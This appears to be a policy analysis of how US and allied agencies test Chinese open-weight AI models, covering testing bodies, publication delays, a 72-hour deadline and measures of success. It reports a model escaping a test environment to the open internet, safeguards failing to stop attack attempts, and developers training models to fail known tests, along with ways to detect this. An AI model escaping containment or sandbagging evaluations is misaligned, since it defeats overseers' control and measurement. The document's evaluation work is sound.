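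Testing institutes already compare methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Red Lines* considers the network inadequate because some members hedge between the United States and China, and because it has no mandate to share intelligence or coordinate restrictions. The paper proposes monthly meetings of officials from the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan. The officials would agree on common tests and act together against Chinese developers, and the group would disband if it had no measurable results within a year.

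Such a group could act more easily, but its test results would be less credible. When 虎嗅网 published its translation of *Red Lines*, the editors' introduction called the report a product of "confrontational" thinking and said it did not represent objective fact. A testing group set up to restrict Chinese companies would seem to confirm that criticism, probably also to people in countries that rely on Chinese models. The allies could keep joint testing in the broader network and discuss sanctions elsewhere.

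### Private trackers

Private trackers are the fastest. Epoch AI had its first results on Kimi K3 within about a day, and Artificial Analysis had scored GLM-5.3 four days after its launch and ten days before its weights came out, according to SemiAnalysis. Private researchers also find problems that official reports don't mention. Khanna's letter cites a researcher who reported in August that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet.

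Private trackers lack access to classified information, and they choose tests that interest their customers or funders. They are most useful for deciding which models an official body should examine first.

| Home | Access to secrets | Technical skill | Independence | Speed | Public trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian centre | Unreleased American models, by agreement | Strong, but few staff | Weak without a legal duty to publish | One to five weeks in 2026 | Good if it publishes unwelcome results too |
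| Intelligence agency | Best | Strong in cyber | Outsiders can't check it | Not public | Low, especially abroad |
| White House office | Good | Borrowed from other agencies | Weakest | Could be fast | Likely to split by party |
| Allied institutes | Some | Strong in Britain | Better, since no one government controls all of them | One week at best | Probably highest |
| Private trackers | None | Varies | Free of government, but not of funders | One to four days | Depends on the funder |

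The civilian centre is the best body to do the monitoring, provided that the law requires it to publish and that it tests the most important models jointly with at least one ally. In late 2026, CAISI did not meet the first condition and only partly met the second.

### How long an assessment takes

| Model | Days from launch to CAISI's publication | Days from open weights to publication |
|---|---|---|
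| DeepSeek R1 | 253 | 253 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 36 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7 | 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 31 | 31 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 4 days before the weights were due |
| GLM-5.3 | 34 | 20 |

Some of the delay came after CAISI had finished testing, and more testers would not have shortened it. The Just Security article and *Red Lines* were written by the same person, who led AI diplomacy at the State Department when R1 came out. He saw CAISI test the model within a week, but the results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do. CAISI finished testing GLM-5.2 on 8 July and published the results on 17 July, so nine of the 31 days came after the testing was done.

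By the time the public could read about GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 had already launched, and its weights were due ten days later.

The most encouraging case is V4 Pro, which CAISI tested on nine benchmarks, publishing the results within a week. The Kimi K3 assessment was just as quick but much narrower, with one exploit benchmark and one simulated network. A fairly broad test therefore seems achievable in a week when nobody delays the result.

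### What three days can show

*Red Lines* would apply its proposed 72-hour deadline to each major Chinese release, including important upgrades. The Commerce Department would announce the covered developers in advance, starting with seven. Officials, and allies where appropriate, would receive any classified findings within 96 hours. The report proposes that Congress provide at least $10–20 million a year for this work, one to two times CAISI's entire 2026 appropriation.

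CAISI has never met that deadline when counting from a model's launch. Counting from the release of the weights is more realistic when a developer offers a hosted version first. For GLM-5.3, this would have given CAISI 17 days.

Testers can run automated tests in three days if their machines are ready. *Red Lines* calls for testing, at a minimum, whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent, whether users can get around the safeguards, and whether the model repeats Communist Party positions. These results are useful to a company considering the model. But a hospital needs to know what attackers can do with the model, so a rapid assessment should always test attack skills too.

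In a short test, a success is stronger evidence about a model's ability than a failure. If Kimi K3's true success rate on the simulated company network is the 10 percent seen in the joint test, another ten attempts would all fail about 35 percent of the time. Testers who saw only those failures might have told defenders that no open-weight model could complete the attack.

Haste also leaves less time to find mistakes. When Japan's AI Safety Institute first ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, a faulty set-up made the model look weaker than GLM-5.2. Under a three-day deadline, the institute might have published that score. Before publishing a low score, testers should read the logs and confirm that the model submitted answers, which would catch some of these errors.

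Some questions take longer to answer. Researchers often measure uplift, or how much a model helps people do something, by comparing volunteers who have the model with others who don't. NIST is taking comments on draft guidance for uplift studies until February 2027. Testers also need time to fine-tune a model and see what it can do without its safeguards. A reliable estimate of the model's lag requires a broad set of tests.

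The 72-hour deadline is therefore worth adopting for a short notice that lists the capabilities observed so far and those not yet tested. The notice should not offer reassurance. A full assessment could follow within a month, with corrections as needed. CAISI and UK AISI already do something somewhat similar. They called their Kimi K3 report preliminary and updated it on 12 August.

### Measures of success

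An agency can look busy by publishing many reports, so Congress should judge it by what the reports achieve.

**Lead time** is the number of days by which a public warning precedes the release of the weights. CAISI's four assessments of 2026 had lead times of +4 days for Kimi K3, −7 for V4 Pro, −20 for GLM-5.3 and −31 for GLM-5.2, so on average they came about two weeks late. Some developers publish the weights on launch day, so an agency can't always warn first, but it can aim for a lead time no worse than −3 days.

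**Accuracy** is harder to measure because nobody observes the true lag. The agency can keep some tests unchanged for several years, rerun old models on new private tasks, and report how far each estimate moves. It can also make checkable forecasts, such as a range of months in which it expects an open-weight model to reach a certain level of attack skill. If it considers each range 80 percent likely to be right, about eight out of ten should contain the actual date. A forecaster whose ranges were the right width would get five or fewer out of ten right only about 3 percent of the time, so a score that low would strongly suggest overconfidence.

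**Missed releases** are models that proved important but that the agency did not test in time. Random checks would rarely find them. In the earlier invented example, testing ten unflagged models would have only a 3 percent chance of finding an important one. The agency would learn more by reviewing every serious AI-assisted attack and every surprising result from an outside tester to see whether it had tested the model beforehand.

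**False alarms** come in two kinds: full evaluations that find nothing dangerous, which use up staff time, and public warnings that other testers can't reproduce, which damage the agency's credibility. The agency should count the two separately, or it may start testing too few models in order to improve its record.

The most important measure is whether test results change decisions. Officials could write down what they intend to do before they see a result, then record whether they did it. CAISI's tests would probably fail this measure for the June export order, which they seem to have had little effect on. They may have more effect on federal purchasing, because CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to support evaluations when the government buys AI. Some tests will rightly confirm what officials already planned, but if none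 changes a decision in two years, the money would probably do more good spent on patching software.

### Signs of failure

Politicians have already used the results selectively. Lutnick publicly presented the Kimi K3 assessment as proof of American dominance in AI, and he had made a similar claim when NIST published the DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025. The Kimi K3 tests did show a clear American lead, but only in cyber skills, and the same report found that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended network by itself.

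Khanna used the same assessment to make the opposite case. He quoted its finding that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting attacks, but left out that the model performed well below the leading American ones. *Red Lines* warns that judging China's progress by its distance from the United States encourages complacency when the gap grows and defeatism when it shrinks. An agency can make selective quotation harder by opening every report by stating what the model newly enables attackers to do and how it compares with other models.

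The timing of publication can also reveal political interference. The agency published its assessments of V4 Pro and Kimi K3, which both clearly trailed the American models, after seven days, but published its assessment of GLM-5.3, the most dangerous of the group, after 34. These cases are too few to prove interference, especially since the R1 results took more than eight months even though they also favoured American models. But if the agency published the date it finished each test, outsiders could see over several years whether unwelcome results took longer to appear.

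Developers may also tune their models to tests they know. ExploitBench is especially vulnerable to this because it is small and public, and CAISI, UK AISI, the Japanese institute and Z.ai itself have all used it. The agency should regularly write new tasks of the same kind. If a model does much worse on the new tasks than on the old ones, its developer has probably trained it on the old tasks or very similar ones.

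A developer that fears a warning might train its model to fail known attack tests. Testers could check for this by briefly training the model on similar tasks. A sudden large improvement would suggest that it already had the skill. Reports of real attacks provide another check, since criminals have no reason to limit what a model can do.

An outside body should judge the agency on all of this. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, could check the record once a year, with access to the classified results and the assessments that officials chose not to publish.
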